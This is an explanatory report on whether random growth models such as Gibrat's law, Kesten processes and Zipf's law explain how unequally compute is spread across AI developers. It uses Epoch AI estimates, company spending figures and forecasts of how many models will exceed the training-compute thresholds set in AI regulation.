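# Random growth models and the distribution of compute and capability gains across AI developers

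## Compute budgets, heavy tails and random growth

Random growth models describe how the members of a group, such as cities, firms or private fortunes, can become very unequal in size without any of them having a lasting advantage. In each period, every member grows or shrinks by a random percentage. Long runs of good luck are rare, but because the changes compound, the few members that have one end up many times larger than the rest. Economists have applied such models to firms since the 1930s, and the theory is well developed. Among the companies that develop advanced AI systems, a few have far more computing power than the others. Does repeated random percentage growth explain that inequality, and what would have to be true of the developers for it to do so? Nobody appears to have published a fit of a random growth model to AI developers' computing power, and the first systematic public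 estimates of what each large developer uses date only from September 2026.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which access to compute (the field's word for computing power) leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. This loop is a plausible reason to expect large and small developers to grow by similar percentages, since a developer with twice the compute has roughly twice the revenue to reinvest. But if large developers earn more per chip than small ones, they also grow faster in percentage terms, and the inequality comes from an advantage of size instead of from luck. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, points out that growth independent of size fits most naturally with constant returns to scale, where doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Many standard theories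 of the firm assume increasing returns.

Forecasters need the answer partly to judge how many developers will stay near the frontier. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) counted five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build artificial general intelligence, and described the barrier to newcomers as "increasingly insurmountable". That list should stay much as it is if a lasting advantage produced it, but chance can reshuffle it if it came from random differences in growth rates.

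How far a leader can pull away depends on the same distinction. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a deliberately simple illustration in which two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow it 33% faster than the world as a whole. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. This result assumes that the difference in growth rates lasts. In a pure random growth model, the leader has the same chance of growing quickly as everyone else. Luck may widen or erase its proportional lead, but the lead has no tendency to grow.

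Daily stock returns roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values thin out slowly. Gabaix calculates that a move of ten standard deviations is therefore 125 times rarer than a move of two, whereas under a bell curve it would be rarer by a factor of 10²². In a market of about 1,000 stocks, a ten-standard-deviation move in some stock happens almost daily. Forecasters of AI capability also have to choose between these distributions when estimating how often large jumps will occur, but they have much less data to guide the choice.

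### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"Inequality in compute" may refer to inequality in the chips companies own, the compute they use, or the compute that goes into individual models. People also use the term loosely for inequality in what the models can do.

Ownership is the easiest measure of compute to observe and the least informative about developers. Epoch AI estimates that five very large data-centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their compute from such companies, so they hardly appear in ownership figures. Ownership also overstates the compute available to Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind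 shares the rest with other internal uses.

A developer's compute budget is the computing power, owned or rented, that it can use for research, training and serving models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the uses: several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, AI agents that work inside the company, and service to outside customers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on theoretical peak speed, which actual workloads do not reach.

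Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into one model. A compute budget is the amount a developer can use per unit of time, and one model may take only a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars, and the shares of actual operations may differ from the shares of spending because experiments use chips less efficiently. Even so, two developers with equal budgets could easily differ greatly in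 the size of their largest training runs.

Capability is what the finished model can do, which researchers measure with benchmark scores or the length of the tasks it completes. It depends on training compute, but models trained with the same compute can differ in capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, yet finds large differences in performance among models from the same developer.

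How concentrated the AI industry appears can depend on what is measured. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses a standard index of market concentration, the sum of squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index is near 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, which is about what nine equal firms would give. It is around 490 for frontier models released in 2025, or about what twenty equal developers would give. In cloud computing, by contrast, three companies hold 63% of the market. None of these figures measures compute budgets.

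A growth model suits the compute budget best because next year's fleet is this year's fleet plus additions minus retirements. Each training run's size is set anew, so any regular growth in run size comes from the budget and from decisions about how to divide it.

### Two kinds of heavy tail

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Benhabib and Bisin (2019) reserve the term "thick tails" for power laws, while Dodds (2024), in *Lognormals and friends*, also counts the lognormal as heavy-tailed. The wider definition is more convenient here because the lognormal and the power law are the two candidate distributions that random growth produces.

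A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With σ = 1.4, about two thirds of values lie within a factor of four of the median.

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. Above some minimum size x_min, the chance that a member exceeds size x is

P(size > x) = (x / x_min)^(−ζ).

The tail exponent ζ (zeta) determines how fast the chance of exceeding x falls as x grows. Doubling x halves the chance if ζ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if ζ = 2, so a smaller ζ means more inequality. Most real data follow this rule only above a certain size, which is why researchers speak of a power-law tail. Papers differ in which exponent they report. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the density, which is ζ + 1, so its 2.30 for American cities is a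 ζ of 1.30.

The special case ζ = 1 is Zipf's law. A city's size is then roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second-largest city has about half the population of the largest, and the third-largest has about a third. Gabaix finds an exponent of 1.03 for American metropolitan areas with more than 250,000 people.

The table compares how likely a Pareto distribution and a thin-tailed exponential distribution are to produce members far above the median. For the Pareto rows, combining Newman's formulas for the median and the tail gives a chance of ½ × k^(−ζ) of exceeding k times the median.

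| Distribution | More than 10 times the median | More than 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.4 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Pareto, ζ = 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pareto, ζ = 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

The lognormal with σ = 1.4 and the Pareto with ζ = 1 give the same chance of exceeding ten times the median. At a hundred times the median, the Pareto chance is ten times the lognormal one. At a thousand times, the chances are about 1 in 2,000 for the Pareto and 1 in 2.5 million for the lognormal. The two therefore differ much only far into the tail, where a group of a few dozen developers has few members or none. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* found that researchers in many fields have had the same argument over which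 of the two fits their data, and that very small changes to a growth model switch its outcome from one to the other.

The exponent ζ also determines whether a Pareto distribution has a finite mean and variance. The mean is infinite when ζ is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite when ζ is 2 or below. Any actual sample has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, the average of one sample is no guide to the next, because occasionally a single enormous member outweighs all the others together. Similarly, when the variance is infinite, the standard deviation of a sample never converges as the sample grows. A lognormal has a finite mean and variance for any σ.

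When ζ is just above 1, the mean exists, but the top of the distribution still holds most of the total. By Newman's formula, the largest fifth of members hold 86% of the total at ζ = 1.1 and 45% at ζ = 2. The world's stock of chips is finite, so any power law for developers' compute needs an upper limit. Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, considers such limits minor in most applications, just as a bell curve describes human heights well even though it allows negative ones. This reasoning is weaker for AI compute, because two companies may soon use a large part of the total supply.

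### The growth equation

Most random growth models are versions of one equation. Next period's size equals this period's size times a random factor, plus a random addition:

S(t+1) = A(t+1) × S(t) + B(t+1).

Here S is size, A is the random growth factor and B is the random addition, or additive noise. If a developer starts the year with 100,000 H100e, draws a growth factor of 3 and receives an addition of 20,000, it ends the year with 320,000. The addition might be a founding investment, a government grant of computing time or anything else that does not scale with what the developer already has. It is negligible for a very large developer but may be a start-up's entire fleet. Proportional growth, or Gibrat's law, is the assumption that A has the same distribution for large and small developers.

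Whether B is present matters more than how large it is. If B is always zero, the logarithm of size is a sum of random steps, so sizes approach a lognormal distribution whose spread keeps growing. With a positive B, the model is a Kesten process, and sizes can settle into a fixed distribution with a power-law tail. Takayasu, Watanabe and Takayasu (2013) show in *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* that this requires the factor to sometimes exceed 1 but the average of its logarithm to be negative, so that a typical member would shrink without the additions. The statistics of the factor alone then determine the tail's exponent. In their simulations, the main results did not depend on the size of the addition, except when it was exactly zero.

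The condition that a typical member shrinks makes sense for AI developers only if size is relative, meaning a developer's compute divided by the average or the total. OpenAI's absolute compute, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But a developer that triples its compute while the average quadruples has shrunk by a quarter relative to the average. Gabaix calls such a normalisation important in any economic application, because a steady distribution cannot exist without it.

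A distribution is stationary if it keeps its shape over time although individual members move within it. The distribution of heights in a primary school looks much the same every September, even though every child who stayed has grown, because the oldest have left and a new class of small children has arrived. The heights of a single class followed from age five to eleven are not stationary. The standard formulas for ζ in a Kesten process hold once the distribution has become stationary, and in a young industry it may still be changing, as it does in the single class.

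Much of the theory was developed to solve this problem. Robert Gibrat argued in 1931 that firms grow in proportion to their size and so have lognormal sizes. Michał Kalecki objected in 1945 that the spread would then increase without end, as *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) recounts. David Champernowne obtained a stable Pareto distribution in 1953 from a model in which people move at random between income classes, and Herbert Simon derived power laws in 1955 for quantities including word counts, incomes and city sizes. Harry Kesten's 1973 theorem gave the equation with random additions a rigorous basis. In 1999 Gabaix showed why cities that grow at random above a very low minimum size should have an exponent close to 1, and two years later Robert Axtell measured an exponent of 1.059 for American firms by number of employees.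 Later work, such as *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008), derives Zipf's law from the birth and death of firms, without a special rule for small ones.

### Additive noise and measurement error

Additive noise can help produce a power law, but measurement error cannot, because only additive noise changes the size that later growth multiplies. The two are easy to confuse because both add a random amount to the size an analyst records. If a developer receives an unexpected grant of 50,000 chips, next year's growth factor applies to those chips, whereas an analyst's overestimate of 50,000 chips has no effect on how the fleet grows.

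Published estimates of compute contain substantial measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate converts the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed into a number of chips. Gabaix shows that thin-tailed noise on top of a power law leaves the exponent unchanged, so such errors need not ruin an estimate of ζ. But this result applies to the far tail, which takes many observations to see, and Epoch AI's estimates cover five developers.

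Estimates of growth rates are less reliable. Epoch AI made a second estimate of OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud computing. The first and second methods give similar figures for the end of 2025, 1.74 and 1.64 million H100e, but quite different ones for the end of 2024, 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 by the first method and 3.2 by the second. The difference comes from the methods, not from the chips OpenAI bought or rented, but it would be mistaken for luck in a test that took published growth rates at face value.

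## How computing power is divided among the largest developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most computing power of any AI developers at the end of 2025, and the fifth-largest developer had a little over a third as much as OpenAI. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American labs. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division. In the table, the fourth column divides each median by the five-lab total of 6.13 million H100e, and the last column gives the shares that Zipf's law implies for five developers.

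| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | 44% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | 11% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | 9% |

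Computing power is divided more evenly among the five developers than Zipf's law predicts. With OpenAI at 1.74 million H100e, the law would give the second developer 872,000 and the fifth 349,000. OpenAI would then have five times as much as the fifth developer, but going by the median estimates it has 2.8 times as much. The concentration index, calculated here from shares written as fractions, is about 0.22, compared with 0.20 for five equal developers and 0.28 for five that followed Zipf's law.

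### How Epoch AI builds the estimates

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from electrical power, spending, or the chips their parent companies own. Its Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the resulting compute, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that the input ranges involve some guesswork, so the intervals depend partly on how unsure the analysts judged themselves to be.

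The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025. Estimating its compute from this figure requires a guess about which chips it runs. Under the specifications Epoch AI uses, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents, so GB200s provide about 1.8 times as much computing power for the same electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips.

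The main input for estimating Anthropic's computing power is a figure from its rival OpenAI. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI used the memo to argue that it had a structural lead while both companies were moving towards stock-market listings, which gave it a reason to pick a low figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI widens the estimate to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips.

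Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a smaller fleet than the power figures do. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, whereas its 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. With 42% of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e and ranked fourth. But spending could understate the fleet, which may have grown mostly late in the year, and Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips probably cost less per unit of compute. The chip count also supports the higher estimate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, or roughly 660,000 H100e, not counting any Nvidia or Google chips.

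The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest, because they depend on how each parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100e owned by Google and reduces this to 3.4 million that were running. It then assumes that DeepMind's models and research used about 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Neither percentage comes from a disclosure, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. For Meta, Epoch AI similarly assigns about half of 1.7 million running H100e to the lab and most of the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, a split it calls "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

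SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute is in two data-centre sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose chip counts SpaceX has largely made public. Even so, Epoch AI has published two figures for SpaceXAI's total, 615,000 H100e and, in its documentation, 635,000. There it also allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running.

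### How far errors could change the picture

Overlapping intervals can make the ranking look less certain than it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that two companies' estimates may share a source of error, such as the total number of Nvidia chips sold, that shifts both in the same direction. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap widely, yet Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. It also thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth and Meta's lab was probably not first. It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranked higher.

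The fairly even division of computing power among the five developers is more certain than their ranking. Even if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and SpaceXAI at the bottom of its own, the ratio between them would be 4.6 to 1, below the 5 to 1 expected under Zipf's law. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the concentration index would rise only to 0.24. The five would match Zipf's law only if several of the estimates were wrong at once, each in a particular direction.

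How a developer's compute is defined matters about as much. Epoch AI leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI didn't pay for it and probably didn't control it. It counts the equivalent compute for Anthropic, which pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. Including Microsoft's share could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e, which would be 3.5 times SpaceXAI's total.

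The developers also differ in the share of compute they use to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half to serve its products. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on serving, a split of 60 to 40. If chips were divided in the same proportions as spending, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100e for research and development and OpenAI had about 870,000. That would put OpenAI's lead in research and development compute at about 20%, compared with 46% in total compute.

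### What changed during 2026

Epoch AI had not updated the comparison by late November 2026, when its *Leading AI companies* still gave 9 September as the date of the latest data on chip users. The evidence for 2026 is mainly spending figures and announced deals.

Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to the company's listing prospectus, cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

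These sums are a poor guide to the number of chips. Short-term compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The difference may be very large. SpaceX agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100e for $920 million a month from October 2026, or $4.50 per H100e-hour, while long-term contracts in 2025 cost around $1.50. At $1.50 an hour, $10 billion would rent 3 million H100e for a quarter. If Anthropic paid $4.50 an hour for the $5 billion of short-term compute and $1.50 for the rest, it had about 2 million.

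Forecasts for the end of the year differ just as much, so Anthropic could be far behind OpenAI or level with it by then. OpenAI predicted in its memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts, while Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Compute can also move from one developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. By the middle of the year, SpaceX's fleet had grown to around 1.4 million H100e, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. The Google contract would reduce that to roughly 800,000, although Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to keep growing. The Anthropic deal transferred compute from SpaceXAI, the fifth-largest developer, to Anthropic, the third-largest. A model in which each developer grows independently does not allow for such transfers.

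### Owners and users

The same five developers differ far more in the chips that they or their parent companies own than in the compute they use. At the end of 2025, Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, Meta had 1.7 million and SpaceX had at least 550,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost no chips. Counting those two companies' holdings as zero gives a concentration index of 0.46, more than twice the index for compute used.

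Ownership is also concentrated worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that the five large cloud and internet companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a rounder "two-thirds", up from about 60%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total.

The five labs used a smaller share of the world's compute than the five largest owners held. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The labs' combined 6.1 million is 38% of 16 million. If installation took longer and only 12 million were running, the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab would fall too, and the five labs would have used about 47%. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies that run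 freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

On the concentration index's 10,000-point scale, the five owners contribute at least 1,150 points to the world total for compute owned. The minimum assumes that the four after Google hold equal shares. For compute used, the five labs contribute about 330 points, assuming 16 million H100e were running. Nobody knows how the other 62% is divided among the remaining users, so the full index for compute used could be much higher.

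A developer that rents its chips depends on the chips' owners for growth. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

### The gap below the top five

The best figures for smaller developers come from MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table shows their part-year figures as annual rates, alongside the reported spending of OpenAI and Anthropic.

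| Developer | Period | Compute spending per year | Share for research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $384 million | 95% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $240 million | 79% |

OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on compute as Anthropic, which spent 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. For research and development alone, Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. These gaps are smaller because the small companies had fewer users to serve. The gap with Z.ai would be a little smaller still if its figure were complete. Denain and Wu note that it covers fees to outside compute providers but not the hardware that Z.ai owns or leases itself.

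At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, Z.ai's spending would rent roughly 15,000 to 29,000 H100e and MiniMax's roughly 9,000 to 18,000. SpaceXAI had at least twenty times as much computing power as Z.ai, but was within a factor of three of OpenAI. Most of the inequality in these figures is therefore between the top group and the developers below it.

If Zipf's law held from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e down, a developer of Z.ai's size would rank between 60th and 120th, with more than fifty developers between SpaceXAI and Z.ai. If few such developers exist, the distribution has a gap that neither a lognormal nor a power law would normally produce, and the developers would be better described as two groups with different access to capital and chips. If many exist, the apparent gap only reflects which companies publish their accounts.

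Reflection AI, a start-up that rents chips from SpaceX, is in this range. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, puts Reflection's capacity at 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts in late 2026, or about 65,000 to 100,000 H100e if all of it runs Nvidia's GB300 chips. Thinking Machines Lab has contracts for tens to perhaps a few hundred megawatts, as well as a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2028, little more than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

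Chinese developers could occupy much of the middle, though probably none belonged in the top group in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the AI computing power sold by the end of that year, or about a million H100e. A single developer would have needed about 60% of this to match SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's estimate excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, both of which may be substantial. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

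No usable estimate exists for most developers outside the top five. Epoch AI's explorer does not yet include any Chinese lab, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that there is too little data to track how the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed. Even Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of revenue, staff and spending, omits Alibaba for lack of data. Four newer labs, Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop, have not disclosed their computing capacity.

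Omitting the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon is more serious, because they could change the top of the ranking as well as the middle. Epoch AI presumes that these labs use much less compute than DeepMind or Meta's lab, since their models appear much less advanced, but it concedes that they may have quite a lot of compute, given the size of their parent companies.

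## How training runs are spread out below the largest one

Epoch AI has estimated the compute budgets of only five developers, but the training compute of hundreds of models. In a typical year, a few training runs come close to the largest, and the rest are spread over several factors of ten below it. Near the top, each tenfold range of compute contains about the same number of models, whereas under Zipf's law each would contain ten times as many as the range above it.

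The size of a training run is a poor measure of the size of its developer. Final training runs accounted for only a small part of the compute spending that Denain and Wu examined, and one developer may release many models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of them.

Two studies from the spring of 2025 modelled how run sizes vary to forecast how many models would exceed the compute thresholds in AI regulation. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53 and the US Diffusion Framework.

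### From shares of compute to numbers of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They looked at what share of all training compute went to models up to a given size, and found that it follows a simple rule:

share of compute in models up to size m = (m / M)^k.

Here M is the training compute of the largest run, and k lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is exactly 1, models trained with up to a tenth of M account for a tenth of the total compute, and models trained with up to a hundredth of M account for a hundredth. Models trained with more than a tenth of M therefore account for the other 90%.

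The tail exponent ζ follows from k in two steps. The compute that goes to models of about size m is the slope of the curve above, which is proportional to m^(k−1). Dividing by m, the compute of one such model, gives the number of models, so

density of models ∝ m^(k−2).

A Pareto distribution has a density proportional to m^(−ζ−1), so ζ = 1 − k, and Kumar and Manning's range for k gives ζ between −0.1 and 0.1. At k = 0.9, each tenfold range of m contains 26% more models than the range above it. At k = 1 the numbers are equal, and at k = 1.1 each range contains 21% fewer. Zipf's law, which has ζ = 1, would require k to be close to 0.

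An exponent this low makes sense only because the distribution stops at M, since without an upper limit a power law with ζ at or below 0 would have infinitely many models above any size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the second of the two studies, calls the distribution "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few models are at the frontier and many are far below it. Growth theory uses the term more strictly than this, because when runs are spread evenly over factors of ten, the largest run has close rivals.

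Kumar and Manning's counts of models near the frontier are a check on the exponent. The last two columns of the table show each rule's prediction for 2023, given the 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

| Distance below the largest run | 2020 | 2023 | Equal numbers per factor of ten | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
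| Within a factor of 32 | 11 | 17 | 16.5 | 37 |

The even spread fits both years well. The exponent ζ that reproduces the ratio of the last row to the first is about 0.16 for 2020 and 0.10 for 2023. With so few models, somewhat higher values are also possible. An exponent of 0.5 would put 8 of the 17 models from 2023 within a factor of ten of the largest, and the difference between 8 and the observed 11 could easily be chance. Zipf's law would put only 5 there.

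Another dataset points to more spread than Zipf's law predicts. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much training compute as those at the 5th. For a Pareto distribution this ratio is 19^(1/ζ), which is 19 under Zipf's law (ζ = 1), and a ratio of 1,321 requires ζ = 0.41. But the models come from several years, so some of the spread is due to growth in compute over that time. The ratio is also compatible with a lognormal distribution with σ = 2.2, or with an even spread on a log scale over about three and a half orders of magnitude.

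### How much the largest run takes

The largest run's share of a year's training compute has varied from about 10% to 78% in Kumar and Manning's data. If k is 1, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, divided by this share. A share of 78% implies about 3 models, and a share of 10% implies 23. The 11 models in this range in 2023 would correspond to a share of 21%.

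Epoch AI's study finds a similar relationship using a different method. In its median scenario, the total training compute of all models is about five times that of the largest run. For that ratio, the formula gives 11 or 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the scenario has 11 in 2030.

But the even spread can't continue very far down. The same scenario has 162 models in 2030, which at 11 per factor of ten would extend over 15 factors of ten. A single H100 could finish the smallest of those runs in seconds. So there must be more models per factor of ten lower down, as in a lognormal, where the numbers rise towards the median. These smaller models have little effect on Kumar and Manning's k. At k = 1, models below a thousandth of the largest run's size use 0.1% of the compute, and even ten times as many would use only about 1%.

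### The models that the data leave out

Both studies rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. Large models qualify almost automatically because of their training cost, but small ones usually need many citations or users to qualify. A paper may take years to reach the 1,000 citations that the citation criterion requires.

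In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had an estimate of training compute. The largest run at that time had used more than 1,000 times as much compute as this threshold. The database therefore makes the distribution look flatter than it is, and the estimate of ζ too low. Kumar and Manning treat values of k below 1 as a correction for this, since a lower k assigns more compute, and so more models, to the small sizes.

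Models missing from the database probably don't explain why the data near the frontier depart from Zipf's law. Under that law, about 26 models in 2023 would have been between a tenth and a thirty-second of the largest run's size, but Kumar and Manning count 6. The database would have to be missing three quarters of the models in a range that Epoch AI considers well covered. Among smaller models, where the database may be missing that large a share, a much higher exponent remains possible.

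Removing the notability rule would help only partly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a wider list of all known models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, and a narrower list of models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The wider list still omits models that developers never announced, and the narrower one selects models by training compute, which is the quantity under study.

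Neither study fits a standard distribution to the data, and these gaps are a good reason not to. A lognormal or Pareto curve would have to fit small models as well as large ones, so it would partly reflect Epoch AI's criteria. Kumar and Manning instead model shares of compute, to which small models contribute little. Epoch AI uses the historical histogram directly. It fits a trend to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, records how far each model lies above or below the trend, and rescales the results so that the largest run equals 1.

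Epoch AI found no clear trend in the histogram's shape from year to year, as expected if the distribution of relative sizes is stationary. But the shape varies enough that using the 2010 histogram instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted number of models by up to a factor of two.

### The forecasts

Epoch AI first calculates the size of the largest run in each future year from investment in hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then adjusts the histogram so that a chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and draws that year's models from it. In the median scenario, past trends continue and lead to a $200 billion training cluster in 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only 3 models a year are near the frontier. The aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster and 56 such models.

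The table shows the predicted totals above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's run from the conservative scenario to the aggressive one.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 (61–528) |

The even spread is enough to roughly reproduce Kumar and Manning's medians. Suppose that each factor of ten gains 11 models a year, as in 2023, and that the largest run starts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, and grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. In 2025 the largest run is 0.66 factors of ten above the 10²⁶ threshold, so about 7 models exceed it. That distance grows by 0.7 a year, so each year adds about 8 more models than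 the year before. The totals for 2025 to 2028 are 7, 22, 45 and 75, compared with Kumar and Manning's 7, 24, 47 and 81. The count accelerates because the largest run moves further above a fixed threshold, even though the distribution of runs below the largest keeps its shape.

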